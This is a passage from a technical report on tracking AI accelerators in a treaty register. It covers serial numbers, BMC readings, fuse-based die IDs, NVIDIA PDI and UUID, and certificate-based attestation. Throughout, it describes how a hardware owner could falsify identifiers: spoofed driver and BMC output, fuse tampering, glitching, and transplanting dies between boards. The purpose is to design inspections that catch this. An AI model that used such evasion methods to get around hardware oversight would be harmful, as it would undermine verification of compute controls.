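| Baseboard: chassis | Blank | Blank |
| GPU: device | 1091.891.A2 | 0321719078904 |
| GPU: board | 900-21228-3850-100 | No such field |

A program that copied the serial number from these responses into a register could easily record the wrong number or none. The GPU's serial number is in the device entry, while the board entry, the obvious place for a board serial number, has none. The baseboard and the GPU also have the same number, which is probably a placeholder, since sharing a number would be an error on a real machine. The chassis fields may be blank because NVIDIA sells these baseboards to other companies, which put them in their own chassis.

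NVIDIA's sample command also skips the check of the BMC's security certificate. Skipping it is common in laboratories, where many BMCs have certificates that no outside authority has signed. In an inspection over the owner's network, the program would accept an answer from any computer at the right address, including one imitating a BMC. Checking the certificate would help only if the inspector had recorded it earlier or trusted whoever issued it. Even then, the check would authenticate the connection, not the serial number.

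### The access a forger needs

Server manufacturers usually sign their BMC firmware, which makes it harder to replace than a program on the server. The BMC is therefore a useful second source for serial numbers when an intruder has broken into only the operating system. It is less useful against the owner, who administers both the BMC and the operating system. The table lists what each kind of access makes possible.

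| Access | What it allows someone to falsify |
|---|---|
| Administrator account on the operating system | Everything the driver and its tools report; on some servers, also the stored system serial number and UUID |
| Administrator account on the BMC | On some servers, the stored system serial number and UUID |
| Control of the network between inspector and BMC | Redfish answers, if the inspector's program does not check certificates |
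| Ability to run modified BMC firmware | Everything the BMC reports |
| The board on a workbench, and skill in electronics | The number in FRU memory, and possibly the one in the InfoROM |

A data-center owner already has the first three. They also scale well, because software that reports false serial numbers for one server can do so for a thousand. Changing memory chips takes time on each board, so it is more practical for a smuggler who has a few weeks than for an owner who has a day's notice.

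### AMD, Intel and Huawei

Other manufacturers use a similar arrangement. AMD's tool for its Instinct accelerators is amd-smi, and AMD's Linux driver reads the serial number from FRU memory on certain server cards. AMD publishes the driver's source code, so an inspector can study how the driver obtains and reports the number, but an owner can also build a version that reports a different one. AMD's Alveo cards, which carry reprogrammable chips rather than GPUs, also use the standard FRU layout. AMD acquired the Alveo line by buying Xilinx, whose *FRU Board Info* reserves 14 characters for the serial number and puts a checksum at the end of the record.

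The hl-smi tool for Intel's Gaudi accelerators can report serial numbers. On an older Intel accelerator card, the N3000, only the server's BMC can read the FRU memory, according to Intel (2019). This shields the memory from the operating system, but an inspector must rely on the BMC to read it.

Huawei's tool for its Ascend accelerators is npu-smi, and its servers have a BMC called iBMC. Huawei makes the accelerator, the driver and the BMC in its own servers, so a foreign inspector who compared the readings from npu-smi and iBMC would be relying on Huawei for both. In a Dell server with NVIDIA GPUs, the two readings come from different companies.

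None of these tools gives a register a signed serial number. They differ mostly in their commands and field names, so a register covering all four manufacturers would need a separate reader for each or would have to require Redfish.

### When the readings disagree

An owner who wants to pass off a substitute must make the serial numbers from the label, the driver and the BMC match, and may get one wrong. If only the label differs, somebody has probably swapped it or its plate. If only the BMC's number differs, its inventory may be out of date, or the FRU memory may hold another board's number. It is most suspicious if only the driver's number differs, because software is the easiest place to fake one.

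Even so, the inspector may be looking at the wrong GPU. NVIDIA warns that its tool may number GPUs in a different order after a server restarts, so "GPU 3" today may not be the GPU 3 in last year's report. Spreadsheets can also introduce errors, since they drop leading zeros from entries they treat as numbers, and several of NVIDIA's sample serial numbers begin with zeros.

Repairs can also cause innocent mismatches. HPE's server-management software raises an alert when a server's UUID is invalid. HPE's *Invalid UUID of the server hardware* attributes the alert to a new system board that was installed without properly reprogramming the serial number and product ID. Entering the right values updates the UUID. Some mismatches are deliberate. One Lenovo system has trays that contain more than one server, or "node", and Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* tells technicians to give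 each node its own number rather than the one on the tray's label.

If 1% of the accelerators at a 10,000-accelerator site had innocent mismatches, an inspector would have 100 cases to resolve. Most should be easy if the owner keeps repair records and the manufacturer can confirm the replacements. Unexplained mismatches with no repair records would justify a closer inspection, probably with the hardware removed from the chassis.

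Agreement among the three readings does not prove that the declared chips are present. The owner who declared 1,000 H100s and secretly sold 100 could use printed labels, altered driver software and a computer imitating the BMCs to make all three readings for the 100 substitutes match the register. Searching the register for duplicates would not reveal the substitution, because the real chips would be abroad and undeclared. If the buyer also had to declare them, the search would find the same serial numbers at two sites.

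Inspectors can also check the black-box record in the InfoROM, which includes the total time that a GPU has had its driver loaded. This total should never fall and cannot rise by more than 8,760 hours in a non-leap year. Inspectors could detect a substitute if its total was lower than the original's at the last inspection. An owner who can falsify the serial number can falsify this total too, but would have to keep a plausible history for every missing chip.

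Stored serial numbers are much better evidence when investigators read them on their own computer. If police seize a smuggled accelerator and connect it to their own machine, false software on the smuggler's server can't change the serial number they see. To fake it, the smuggler would have had to alter the memory on each board before shipping it.

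## Identifiers burned into the silicon

An accelerator also has a die ID, a number that its maker writes into fuses on the silicon itself. Unlike the serial number in board memory, the die ID cannot be rewritten with ordinary tools, and it stays with the part that does the computing. But an inspector normally reads it through the owner's software, so the owner can still misreport it.

### How a fuse stores a bit

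A common kind of eFuse is a microscopic strip of silicon with a metallic coating. Current passes through it easily at first, and the chip reads that as 0. To set the bit to 1, the chipmaker sends a strong pulse through the strip, which pushes metal atoms out of the narrowest part and raises the resistance many times. The chip has no way to move the atoms back. Some chips instead use antifuses, in which the pulse breaks through an insulating layer and makes a connection, with the same effect for the die ID.

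Many rewritable memories store electric charge, which a voltage or ultraviolet light can remove. Fuses store no charge, so neither method can erase them. But a partly set fuse can give an uncertain reading, so chipmakers often store each bit twice or add error-correcting bits.

Fuses can store more than the ID. The full H100 die design has 144 processing blocks, but the version for eight-GPU servers uses only 132, which lets NVIDIA sell dies with a few defective blocks. Fuses can record which blocks to disable. They can also hold secret keys.

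When a chip powers up, it typically copies its fuse values into registers, which are ordinary circuits that the rest of the chip can read quickly. The firmware and driver then read the values from the registers.

### What the factory writes

Chip factories process silicon wafers in lots of up to 25. Before a finished wafer is cut up, a test machine lowers fine probes onto each die to find out whether it works. Many chipmakers have the machine write the die's lot, wafer, row and column into its fuses. No two dies come from the same spot on the same wafer, so the resulting number, or die ID, is unique without a central counter. If chips start to fail in the field, the chipmaker's engineers can also read their die IDs to see whether they all came from the edges of a few wafers.

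NVIDIA's Linux code for the Tegra 3, a mobile processor from 2011, shows one such layout in full. It assembles a 64-bit ID from these fields:

| Field | Bits |
|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 |
| Vendor | 4 |
| Factory | 6 |
| Lot | 26 |
| Wafer | 6 |
| Column on the wafer | 9 |
| Row on the wafer | 9 |

The lot code has five characters, each a letter or a digit. That allows $36^5$, or about 60 million, codes, which just fit into 26 bits.

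NVIDIA has not published the layout of the IDs in its data-center GPUs. If it is similar, an inspector who knew the layout could reject some invented IDs without checking them against a list. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters and an H100 die has an area of 814 square millimeters, so one wafer can't yield more than 86 dies. A registry that lists 90 H100s from the same wafer must therefore contain errors or fakes.

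The same structure also helps a forger. Someone with one genuine chip could change the column by one and get the ID of the neighboring die, which probably exists. This would not work if the IDs were random. If a manufacturer had issued ten million random 64-bit IDs, a guess would match one about once in two trillion tries, so a check against the manufacturer's list would expose practically every invented ID, though not one copied from a real chip.

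### The standards for reading and tracing dies

Most complex chips have a test port that follows the IEEE 1149.1 standard, often called JTAG. Engineers use it to check the connections on a board and find faults. The IDCODE instruction returns a 32-bit number that identifies the manufacturer, part and version, and this number is the same for every chip of that version. The 2013 revision of the standard added ECIDCODE, which returns an ID for the individual die. Chipmakers can choose whether to support ECIDCODE and what the ID contains.

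An inspector could use the test port to bypass the driver and the operating system. This would probably require removing the module from the server and attaching special equipment. The chipmaker would also have to cooperate, because companies often restrict the port on products they ship. ECIDCODE also provides no signature. An owner with enough time could wire the port's contacts to a small chip that returned a different number.

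SEMI, the trade association of the companies that supply chip factories, has standards for records about chips. E142 defines electronic wafer maps, which manufacturers can use to trace each die from its position on the wafer into a package. T23 covers tracing a single device through the supply chain, and T20 describes a service that buyers can use to check whether a serial number is genuine. These standards are useful to a register because they give chipmakers a common way to record which die went into which product. They don't require NVIDIA to keep such records for its accelerators or show them to a government.

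### NVIDIA's PDI and GPU UUID

NVIDIA's software reports two identifiers for the GPU itself, a UUID and a PDI, both separate from the board serial number. The UUID is a 128-bit value, shown as "GPU-" followed by 32 hexadecimal digits, and NVIDIA describes it as globally unique and immutable. NVIDIA describes the PDI as a 64-bit value with a "uniqueness guarantee".

The PDI is the simpler of the two. NVIDIA's *nvmlPdi_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) defines a structure with only two fields, the 64-bit value and a version number for the interface. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_pdi*, which documents the equivalent Python call, shows that a program specifies a GPU and gets back one number. The call has no place for a nonce or a signature, so the result is only as trustworthy as the computer that ran the call. The Docs.rs manual for a Rust wrapper around the same library lists the PDI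 as available on GPUs from the Pascal generation (2016) onward, which includes nearly every NVIDIA accelerator worth registering.

None of these manuals explains where the PDI comes from. Its length and the Tegra precedent suggest that it is the die ID or a number derived from the die ID. A "device" can also contain more than one die. NVIDIA's B200 has two large dies in one package, which software treats as a single GPU, so its PDI presumably identifies the pair.

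The UUID is probably derived from the PDI. NVIDIA's open driver code includes a SHA-1 format for GPU UUIDs. SHA-1 is a hash function that turns any input into a random-looking 160-bit number, from which the input is hard to recover. The driver or the GPU's firmware could hash the PDI together with a code for the chip model and keep 128 bits of the result. But NVIDIA does not name the input in its manuals, so this is a guess.

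If it is right, the UUID adds length but no uniqueness, because two GPUs of the same model with the same PDI would also have the same UUID. Recording both the UUID and the PDI would still catch typing errors and a forger who forgot to change one of them, but not a forger who knew the formula.

With every driver release, NVIDIA publishes the source code of the kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. Blackwell and later GPUs work only with these open modules. An inspector can therefore study much of the path that an identifier takes, but not the firmware on the GPU or the library behind nvidia-smi, which the published code does not include. The owner gets the same source code, along with NVIDIA's instructions for building the modules.

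Several other fields sound like factory identifiers but aren't. The driver assigns the "board ID" in NVIDIA's output. The "module ID" gives a module's position on its baseboard, and is always 0 for cards that don't use a baseboard. An administrator can also divide an H100 into up to seven smaller virtual GPUs, each with its own UUID, so a script that collects every UUID could count one chip several times.

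GeForce cards appear to report no serial number, so the user in *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* suggested trying the UUID instead. A register that included powerful GeForce cards would have to use the UUID or the PDI.

### AMD, Huawei and the server processors

Other manufacturers also have numbers for individual chips, though they attach them to different parts:

| Number | Length | Part it belongs to |
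|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA PDI | 64 bits | The GPU as software sees it |
| AMD unique ID (MI300X) | 64 bits | One of the package's four I/O dies |
| Huawei Ascend die ID | 160 bits | A particular die in the package |
| Intel or AMD processor inventory number | 64 bits | A server processor |

*drm/amd/pm*, Lazar's change to AMD's Linux driver, made the unique ID readable for GFX 9.4.3, the design AMD uses in its MI300 accelerators. An MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four I/O dies, which handle memory and connections. The driver takes the unique ID from the first I/O die, although the firmware also has fields for the compute dies' serial numbers. Strictly, then, the ID belongs to a die that does not do the computing, but this makes no difference in normal use because nobody can practically take the dies apart and put them into another package.

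In 2021 Jiawei Gu of AMD proposed that the driver should also give each GPU a UUID based on its unique serial number. In *Re*, a reply on the driver's mailing list, König (2021) asked why this would be useful. Anyone keeping a register of these UUIDs would have had to allow for two features of the proposal. GPUs without a serial number would have received a random UUID generated by software, which would have looked just like one based on a serial number. And in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real one with others, the ID would have come from the driver on the host computer, so an inspector running a check there would have seen whatever ID the host supplied.

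AMD's terms can also mislead. AMD's *Identifier Queries* lists calls for a "device ID" and a "vendor ID", both 16-bit codes. Such a device ID identifies a model, so every MI300X accelerator in a data center would return the same value.

Huawei's management library for its Ascend accelerators can return a die ID as five 32-bit numbers. The caller must choose between an "NDIE" and a "VDIE", presumably named after Nimbus and Vitruvian, Huawei's names for the I/O die and the compute die of the original Ascend 910. Of the identifiers in the table, this one comes closest to identifying the compute silicon itself. But a foreign inspector would have to ask Huawei how it assigns the numbers and whether they really come from fuses.

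A server's main processors can have a "protected processor inventory number" (PPIN), which Intel provides in its Xeon line and AMD in its EPYC line. Linux can attach the PPIN to reports of hardware errors so that a data center can find the faulty processor. Only privileged software can read the number, and the server's firmware can disable it and lock that setting until the next restart. These restrictions may be partly a response to the 1999 privacy dispute over the serial number in Intel's Pentium III. A PPIN helps to identify a server, but the owner can turn it off, and it would not change if somebody removed all the accelerators.

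### What a duplicate means

If a register finds the same ID twice, it needs to know whether that could be chance. Suppose that a manufacturer chose its IDs at random from $N$ possible values. Among $n$ chips there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$. As long as the result is small, the chance of any match is therefore about

$$P \approx \frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

In a register of ten million chips with 64-bit IDs, $n=10^7$ and $N=2^{64}\approx 1.8\times10^{19}$, so the probability that at least two chips share an ID by chance is about $2.7\times10^{-6}$, or three in a million. With 32-bit IDs, the same register would contain about 11,600 matching pairs by chance, so a duplicate would mean very little.

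IDs based on wafer positions should never repeat, so random IDs are the more pessimistic case. Either way, a duplicate 64-bit ID points to an error or a fake. The innocent explanations are mostly clerical. Someone may have entered a chip twice, or a previous owner may have failed to report a sale. A factory fault is also possible, but it would probably affect many chips at once. An investigator should therefore check the paperwork first and then ask to see both chips.

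### Fuses that only go one way

Nobody can clear a fuse once it is set, so even on a chip with no other protection, a forger can only change an ID's zeros to ones. A random 64-bit ID has about 32 zeros, so the forger could still change it to any of about four billion other numbers, which would be enough to make a stolen chip unrecognizable.

Copying a particular chip's ID would be much harder. At any given bit the forger is stuck if the chip has a 1 and the target has a 0, which happens a quarter of the time with random IDs. The chance that all 64 bits allow the change is

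$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{64}\approx 10^{-8},$$

or one in a hundred million. Even with ten million registered IDs to choose from, the forger would have only about a 10% chance of finding one that a given chip could imitate.

IDs based on wafer positions are less safe, because neighboring dies share most of their ID bits. In binary, column 6 is 0110 and column 7 is 0111, so a forger could give a die in column 6 its neighbor's ID by setting one fuse. Changing column 7 to column 8 (1000) is impossible, because it would require clearing three fuses, and fuses can't be cleared.

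A chipmaker can prevent all such changes by using a Berger code, which adds a check field that counts the zeros in the ID. For example, the 8-bit ID 10110010 has four zeros, so its check field is 0100. If a forger sets one more bit, three zeros remain and the check field should read 0011, but changing 0100 to 0011 requires clearing a fuse. The method works for any number of changed bits, because setting bits in the ID always lowers the correct count, while setting bits in the check field can only raise the recorded one. A 64-bit ID needs seven check bits because it can have from 0 to 64 zeros.

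The simpler protection is a write lock, a fuse that disables further writing to a group of fuses. Makers of smaller chips document such locks. NXP's manuals for some i.MX processors describe one for factory-written fuses that include the unique ID, and NVIDIA's instructions for its Jetson computers describe a fuse that blocks most later fuse writing. NVIDIA's definitions of the UUID and PDI for data-center GPUs don't mention a lock or a check field. The fuses probably have some protection, since the same technology guards the chip's keys, but a treaty body would want the manufacturer to confirm it.

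### Changing the fuses or changing the answer

Altered driver software can misreport a die ID as easily as a board serial number, even if the fuses are perfectly protected. The table compares this with methods that affect the chip itself and gives rough estimates of the costs.

| Method | Equipment | Risk to the chip | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report in software | A programmer and administrator access | None | Thousands of chips |
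| Setting more fuses | A way around any write lock | Permanent, and a mistake can disable the chip | Limited by the one-way rule |
| Disturbing the power at startup | An electronics bench, from hundreds to thousands of dollars | Moderate, and the effect may not last | One chip at a time |
| Editing the circuit | A focused ion beam, costing from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | High | One chip at a time |

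Most published laboratory work has been on small, cheap chips. Raspberry Pi, a British computer maker, offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the antifuses of its RP2350 microcontroller, and announced the results in January 2025. One winner, Aedan Cullen, briefly disturbed the power supply so that the chip misread its security settings at startup. The security company IOActive read the antifuses themselves with a focused ion beam, a machine that can image and cut features far smaller than a light microscope can show. This required opening the package and destroying the chip.

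Reading fuses in this way threatens secret keys more than IDs, which are not secret. A misreading at startup matters more for IDs, because the registers can then hold a wrong copy even when the fuses are correct. But making a chip skip a security setting is easier than making it report a chosen 64-bit number.

Editing fuses would be harder still. Chip designers already use focused ion beams to cut and join wires in prototypes, but an H100's features are much smaller than a microcontroller's. The technician would probably also have to go in through the back of the die, because its circuits face down toward the package. The work could damage the stacks of memory that share the package, and one failure would destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

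An owner whose chips are inspected remotely, or through the owner's own server, would therefore falsify the software and leave the fuses alone. Altering the fuses makes sense mainly for someone who expects the authorities to read the chip on a computer they control. Customs officers could do this with seized goods, but smugglers would have to alter every chip in a shipment in case one was caught. For seized chips, the die ID is much stronger evidence than a label or a serial number in board memory, which a smuggler can change for far less money.

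### When a die moves to another board

Repair shops can remove a chip package from one board and solder it to another. The work requires a heating station that costs thousands of dollars, a skilled technician and a willingness to lose some chips. Workshops in China have done it commercially with NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming cards, moving the GPUs to new boards with more memory and with coolers that suit servers. An H100 is harder to move because its package is large and expensive, but its memory stacks are inside the package and move with the die.

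The die ID moves with the chip, since the fuses are part of the silicon. The PDI should therefore stay the same, and so should the UUID if it is derived from the PDI. The label, the FRU memory and the InfoROM, which stores the board serial number, stay with the original board. After the move, software on a computer that has not been tampered with would report the old PDI with the new board's serial number.

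This gives the owner with 1,000 declared H100s another way to sell 100 of them. The owner could solder the 100 packages to boards from broken modules, sell those, and put dead or cheaper chips on the original boards. The original boards would still have their genuine labels and serial numbers in memory, so a register of board serial numbers would show nothing wrong. An inspector who read the die IDs on a trusted computer, or ran a demanding calculation on the accelerators, would find the substitutes.

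A register can detect transplanted chips by using the die ID as the main entry and recording the board serial number and the date beside it. A transplanted chip then appears as a recorded die on a different board. This should be rare among honest owners, because data centers normally replace a failed H100 module whole, which changes both numbers. If only one number changes, the owner should be able to name the shop that did the repair.

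## How a chip proves its identity with a device certificate

Software on a substitute chip can report a copied serial number or die ID, but it cannot produce a signed response that traces back to another chip's device identity key. NVIDIA's recent accelerators can produce such responses, a feature built for cloud customers who want to confirm that a rented GPU is genuine before sending it private data. An inspector could use the same response to check a register.

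### The keys inside an H100

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the feature works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives a much fuller account. Working with an eight-GPU H100 server, they modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, intercepted the certificates and reports, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU's firmware is closed, so they had to infer some of what happens inside the chip.

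During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the H100's fuses. Gu and colleagues conclude that only SEC2, a small security processor on the die, can access the key. In a conference talk, NVIDIA said that a different processor on the same die handles attestation. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy unimportant for security because anyone who relies on the GPU has to trust both processors. The driver and the operating system cannot read the key, which is what matters for a register.

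The GPU signs its reports with another key, the attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and from measurements of its firmware. The measurements are hashes, so any change to the firmware changes them. In simplified form, with $s$ for the fused secret and $m$ for the measurements, the attestation key is

$$k = F(s, m),$$

where $F$ is a one-way function. A chip that restarts with the same firmware gets the same $k$, and a firmware update gives it a new one. Knowing $m$ is no help to a forger who does not have $s$. The device identity key, which never changes, signs a certificate for whichever attestation key the chip currently has.

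All of this depends on trustworthy firmware, since malicious firmware might sign false reports. The H100 therefore starts in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the next. Some boards also have a security chip outside the GPU, Microchip's CEC1736, which checks the first firmware to run.

### One attestation from start to finish

The verifier, the program that checks the GPU's answer, needs a chain of five certificates.

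| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Key that signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The chip's device identity key |
| Device identity | GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key |
| Provisioner | Driver | NVIDIA's model key |
| Model | Driver | NVIDIA's root key |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | NVIDIA's root key |

Gu and colleagues describe the exchange in this order:

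1. The verifier collects the five certificates and replaces the root certificate with its own copy. Without this replacement, an owner could alter the driver to supply a homemade root and use it to certify a key made on a laptop.
2. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root.
3. It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It sends a nonce and requests a report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key.
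5. It checks the signature on the report with the public key in the attestation certificate, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. It reads the driver and firmware versions in the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions.
7. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with the reference values. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

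If everything matches, the verifier is communicating with a genuine NVIDIA GPU running firmware that NVIDIA recognizes. The results also show whether the GPU started securely and whether its debugging functions are on. An inspector who only wants to know which chip responded could stop after the nonce check, but would then be assuming that the firmware was sound. A mismatch in the measurements doesn't prove that the GPU is fake, because NVIDIA may have no reference values for the version it is running. The inspector should therefore ask for an update and repeat the test before accusing anyone.

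The inspector also needs control of the verifier. In a cloud, the verifier runs in the customer's virtual machine and protects the customer from the cloud company. During an inspection, the owner of the servers has a reason to cheat, so a message from the owner's computer saying that attestation succeeded would be no more trustworthy than a serial number from the same computer. The inspector should choose the nonce and check the signature on a different computer. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its command-line tool can collect evidence from a GPU and can also verify evidence saved in a file, so an owner could collect the reports from 10,000 GPUs and send them to an inspector in another country.

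### Withdrawing a certificate

A manufacturer revokes a certificate when it should no longer be trusted, for example because somebody has extracted the chip's key. The verifier checks each certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard for looking up one certificate at a time, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". An owner who controlled the network might try to replay an old "good" after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate. To prevent this, the query includes its own nonce, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in an attestation result. The result can include the reason for a revocation, and there is a warning if the certificate is only on hold and NVIDIA could later reinstate it.

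A chip still works after its certificate is revoked. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of 100 stolen H100s at a government's request, verifiers would reject the chips' attestations, but the chips would still run computations for anyone who did not ask for an attestation.

An inspector can check the signatures without contacting NVIDIA but needs the company's servers for revocation status and new reference values. Using another company's verifier may not remove this dependence. For example, Intel's verification service checks evidence from Intel processors itself but forwards evidence from NVIDIA GPUs to NVIDIA.

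### Why a signature differs from a serial number

If a serial number is the only proof of identity, anyone who has seen it can repeat it. Attestation relies on a secret that stays on the die, so even an owner who controls the driver, the operating system, the BMC and the network can't copy the secret from them.

To defeat replay, the nonce has to be long enough that it never repeats. In a sample run, NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows 256-bit nonces. Suppose that an owner recorded a million signed answers from a chip before selling it. The chance that a new random nonce would match any of the recorded ones is

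$$\frac{10^6}{2^{256}} \approx 10^{-71}.$$

The sample run uses a single nonce for all eight GPUs in the server. This is safe as long as the verifier checks that the eight responses came from GPUs with eight different device identity keys. Otherwise, an owner with one H100 could use it to produce all eight responses.

In the earlier example, the owner declared 1,000 H100s and secretly sold 100. Cheaper cards with altered software could report the 100 missing serial numbers, but they couldn't produce the missing chips' signatures. The owner could claim that those GPUs were faulty, which would be believable for one or two but hard to explain for a hundred. The inspector could also ask to see the broken modules.

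To pass the test, the owner would have to extract the keys from the chips before selling them, obtain false certificates from NVIDIA, or have the sold chips respond from their new location. All three are much harder than changing a line of text, though attackers have carried out versions of some of them.

### What to write in the register

A firmware update replaces the attestation key, so the device identity certificate is better to record than the attestation certificate. Its serial number and public key could each serve as an identifier. The serial number is short, but it is unique only among certificates from the same issuer, and a reissued certificate would have a new one. The public key stays the same as long as the chip's fused key does. A register could therefore use the public key, or a hash of it, as the main entry, and keep the issuer and serial number because OCSP queries require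 them.

The simplest approach is to store each chip's whole certificate. Each one takes up a kilobyte or two, so certificates for ten million chips would need 10 to 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. With the certificate on file, an inspector could recognize the chip even if the certificate later expired.

Matching the certificate to the older identifiers is harder. The current version of NVIDIA's results includes a "universal entity ID", a hardware model and the firmware versions, but no board serial number. An older version also included the GPU UUID. NVIDIA does not explain how it derives the universal entity ID, so anyone keeping a register should not assume it is the PDI in another form.

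PDIs do appear in some results. In servers with NVSwitch chips, which connect the GPUs to one another, a GPU's result can list the PDIs of its switches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has fields for a switch's own PDI and the PDIs of its GPUs. NVIDIA expands PDI here as "physical data interface" instead of "Per Device Identifier", but the values may well be the same, since a verifier can use the lists to check which GPUs are connected to which switches. However, the fields are optional, and even with them, the inspector of an eight-GPU server would have eight certificates and eight PDIs and no statement of which PDI went with which certificate.

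The practical solution is to record which certificate, die and board belong together when a chip enters the register. NVIDIA could do this at the factory, where it has all three. For chips already in use, an inspector could install one module at a time in a trusted computer and read all its identifiers together. If a later check found an old certificate or die ID with a new board serial number, that would suggest the die had been moved to a different board.

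### What a valid answer leaves open

A valid answer shows that a particular chip, or at least its key, just took part in the exchange, but not where the chip is. An H100 in Shanghai would sign the same nonce as an H100 in Virginia, and its certificate would be just as valid. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA has developed location checking as separate software that customers choose to install, and planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips.

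The certificate also does not name the chip's owner. NVIDIA issues it before the first sale, and nothing in the chip changes when the chip is resold. A thief who has the chip can get it to pass the identity check as easily as the buyer could. Ownership information in the register therefore has to come from sales records, and the certificate can only confirm which chip those records refer to.

The certificate does not identify the server either, because the key is inside the GPU and moves with it. Some systems combine the GPU's report with one from the server's processor. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this with an H100 and an Intel processor, but its design is not meant to stop attacks that physically swap the GPU. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer, but an inspector needs to account for swaps because they are one of the main things an owner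 might do.

The measurement records describe a GPU's firmware and configuration but not its workload, so it can also answer correctly while otherwise idle or in the middle of a training run that an agreement forbids. Proving what a chip has computed requires much more. PAL\*M, for example, runs the whole operation inside a protected virtual machine and hashes the models and data that go in and out, which slows common operations by up to 11%.

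Finally, a chip's answer goes out of date. An owner could pass an inspection in March and ship the chips in April, so whoever runs the register would need to repeat the test. Repeating it would take less work than sending people to read labels, and could be done often enough to reveal a missing chip within days.

### Which NVIDIA products can do it

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence*, attestation evidence is available from the Hopper generation onward. That includes the H100 but not the older A100, which a register would have to identify by its PDI and serial number. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* shows that the procedure for attesting a single GPU is the same on the newer Blackwell chips as on Hopper.

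However, NVIDIA introduced the feature as part of confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU works with a protected virtual machine and encrypts the data that passes between them. The mode requires an Intel or AMD server processor with a matching feature, and switching modes takes effect only after the GPU resets. When Gu and colleagues ran their tests, their server supported the mode for only one GPU at a time. NVIDIA's multi-GPU example has since shown eight H100s and four switches passing together.

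Most owners have little reason to leave confidential computing mode on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared eight B200s with the mode on and off. With it on, running language models was about 1–3% slower with good settings, but training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. If a rule required the mode at all times, the owner of a 10,000-GPU training cluster would therefore lose the output of a thousand GPUs or more. Turning it on just for an inspection would reduce output much less, though it would still interrupt the work.

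Attestation may not require a confidential virtual machine on newer chips. NVIDIA used to list a GPU connected to a confidential virtual machine as a prerequisite for its attestation software. Its current instructions have a separate entry for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", which requires only a supported GPU and software that can collect the evidence, but they do not specify which GPUs are supported.

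Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA launched in May 2026 according to Converge Digest, runs a small program on each server that sends GPU data to NVIDIA. It can attest every GPU in a fleet daily or on demand. In its announcement, NVIDIA says that the service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Because the service is meant for ordinary data centers, attestation on those two generations probably does not depend on confidential computing, although NVIDIA does not address this in the announcement. Anyone running a register should assume that H100s, which are Hopper chips, need confidential computing mode for attestation until NVIDIA states otherwise.

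Fleet Intelligence lists GPUs by site and runs a daily signed check of each, which is already close to what a register would need. It is voluntary and free, and owners use it to look after their own machines. An owner who wanted to hide a sale could choose not to enroll the chips. For a register, enrollment would have to be compulsory, and someone would have to investigate chips that stopped responding.

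### The shared standards

The messages exchanged with an NVIDIA GPU follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a DMTF standard for asking a device for its certificates, challenging it and requesting its measurements. The GPU's evidence is generally the transcript of an SPDM exchange. Like Redfish, SPDM lets one program query many kinds of hardware. It does not specify which manufacturers to trust, so the inspector still needs each manufacturer's root certificate.

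Other parts of an AI server also use SPDM. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network adapters, the BlueField-3 card and the NVLink 6 switch chip. For the separate security chips in its switch systems, NVIDIA (2026) provides the certificate chain through Redfish. Because the answers are signed, an inspector can rely on them more than on a serial number from the same BMC.

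The method of deriving keys from firmware has its own standard, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. A DICE device starts with a unique secret $S_0$. Before starting each layer of firmware, it computes a new secret from the previous one and a hash of that layer:

$$S_{i+1} = F\big(S_i,\ H(\text{layer}_{i+1})\big).$$

It then hides $S_i$, so a flaw in a later layer does not expose the secrets of earlier ones. If somebody alters a layer, that layer and every layer above it get different secrets, and keys made from those secrets no longer match the old certificates.

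According to NVIDIA, one of the BlueField-3's certificates, for example, contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can change, and the certificate below it contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. On the ConnectX-9, NVIDIA stores one certificate in write-protected memory during manufacture, and the adapter generates further certificates each time it starts. A register should record the factory certificate, since the others can change.

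Caliptra is an open-source design for the security block that holds the secret. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022, and chipmakers can build it into their own silicon. Outsiders can study how the block protects the key, which they cannot do with the H100's closed firmware. They would still have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the finished chip matches the published design. A company's support for the project does not prove that a given accelerator contains the block, so whoever runs a register would have to ask about each model.

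The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, has a specification for issuing device identity certificates, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. It distinguishes the device from the "PKI owner", the organization that issues the certificate. In principle, a treaty body could be a PKI owner and certify the chips it had inspected. Support for certificates from other issuers varies, even among NVIDIA's products. The ConnectX-9 has spare slots for customers' certificates, but the security chips in NVIDIA's switch systems accept only NVIDIA's. Keeping a register of each chip's public key provides much of the same benefit without changing the chip.

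### Identity keys in processors and TPMs

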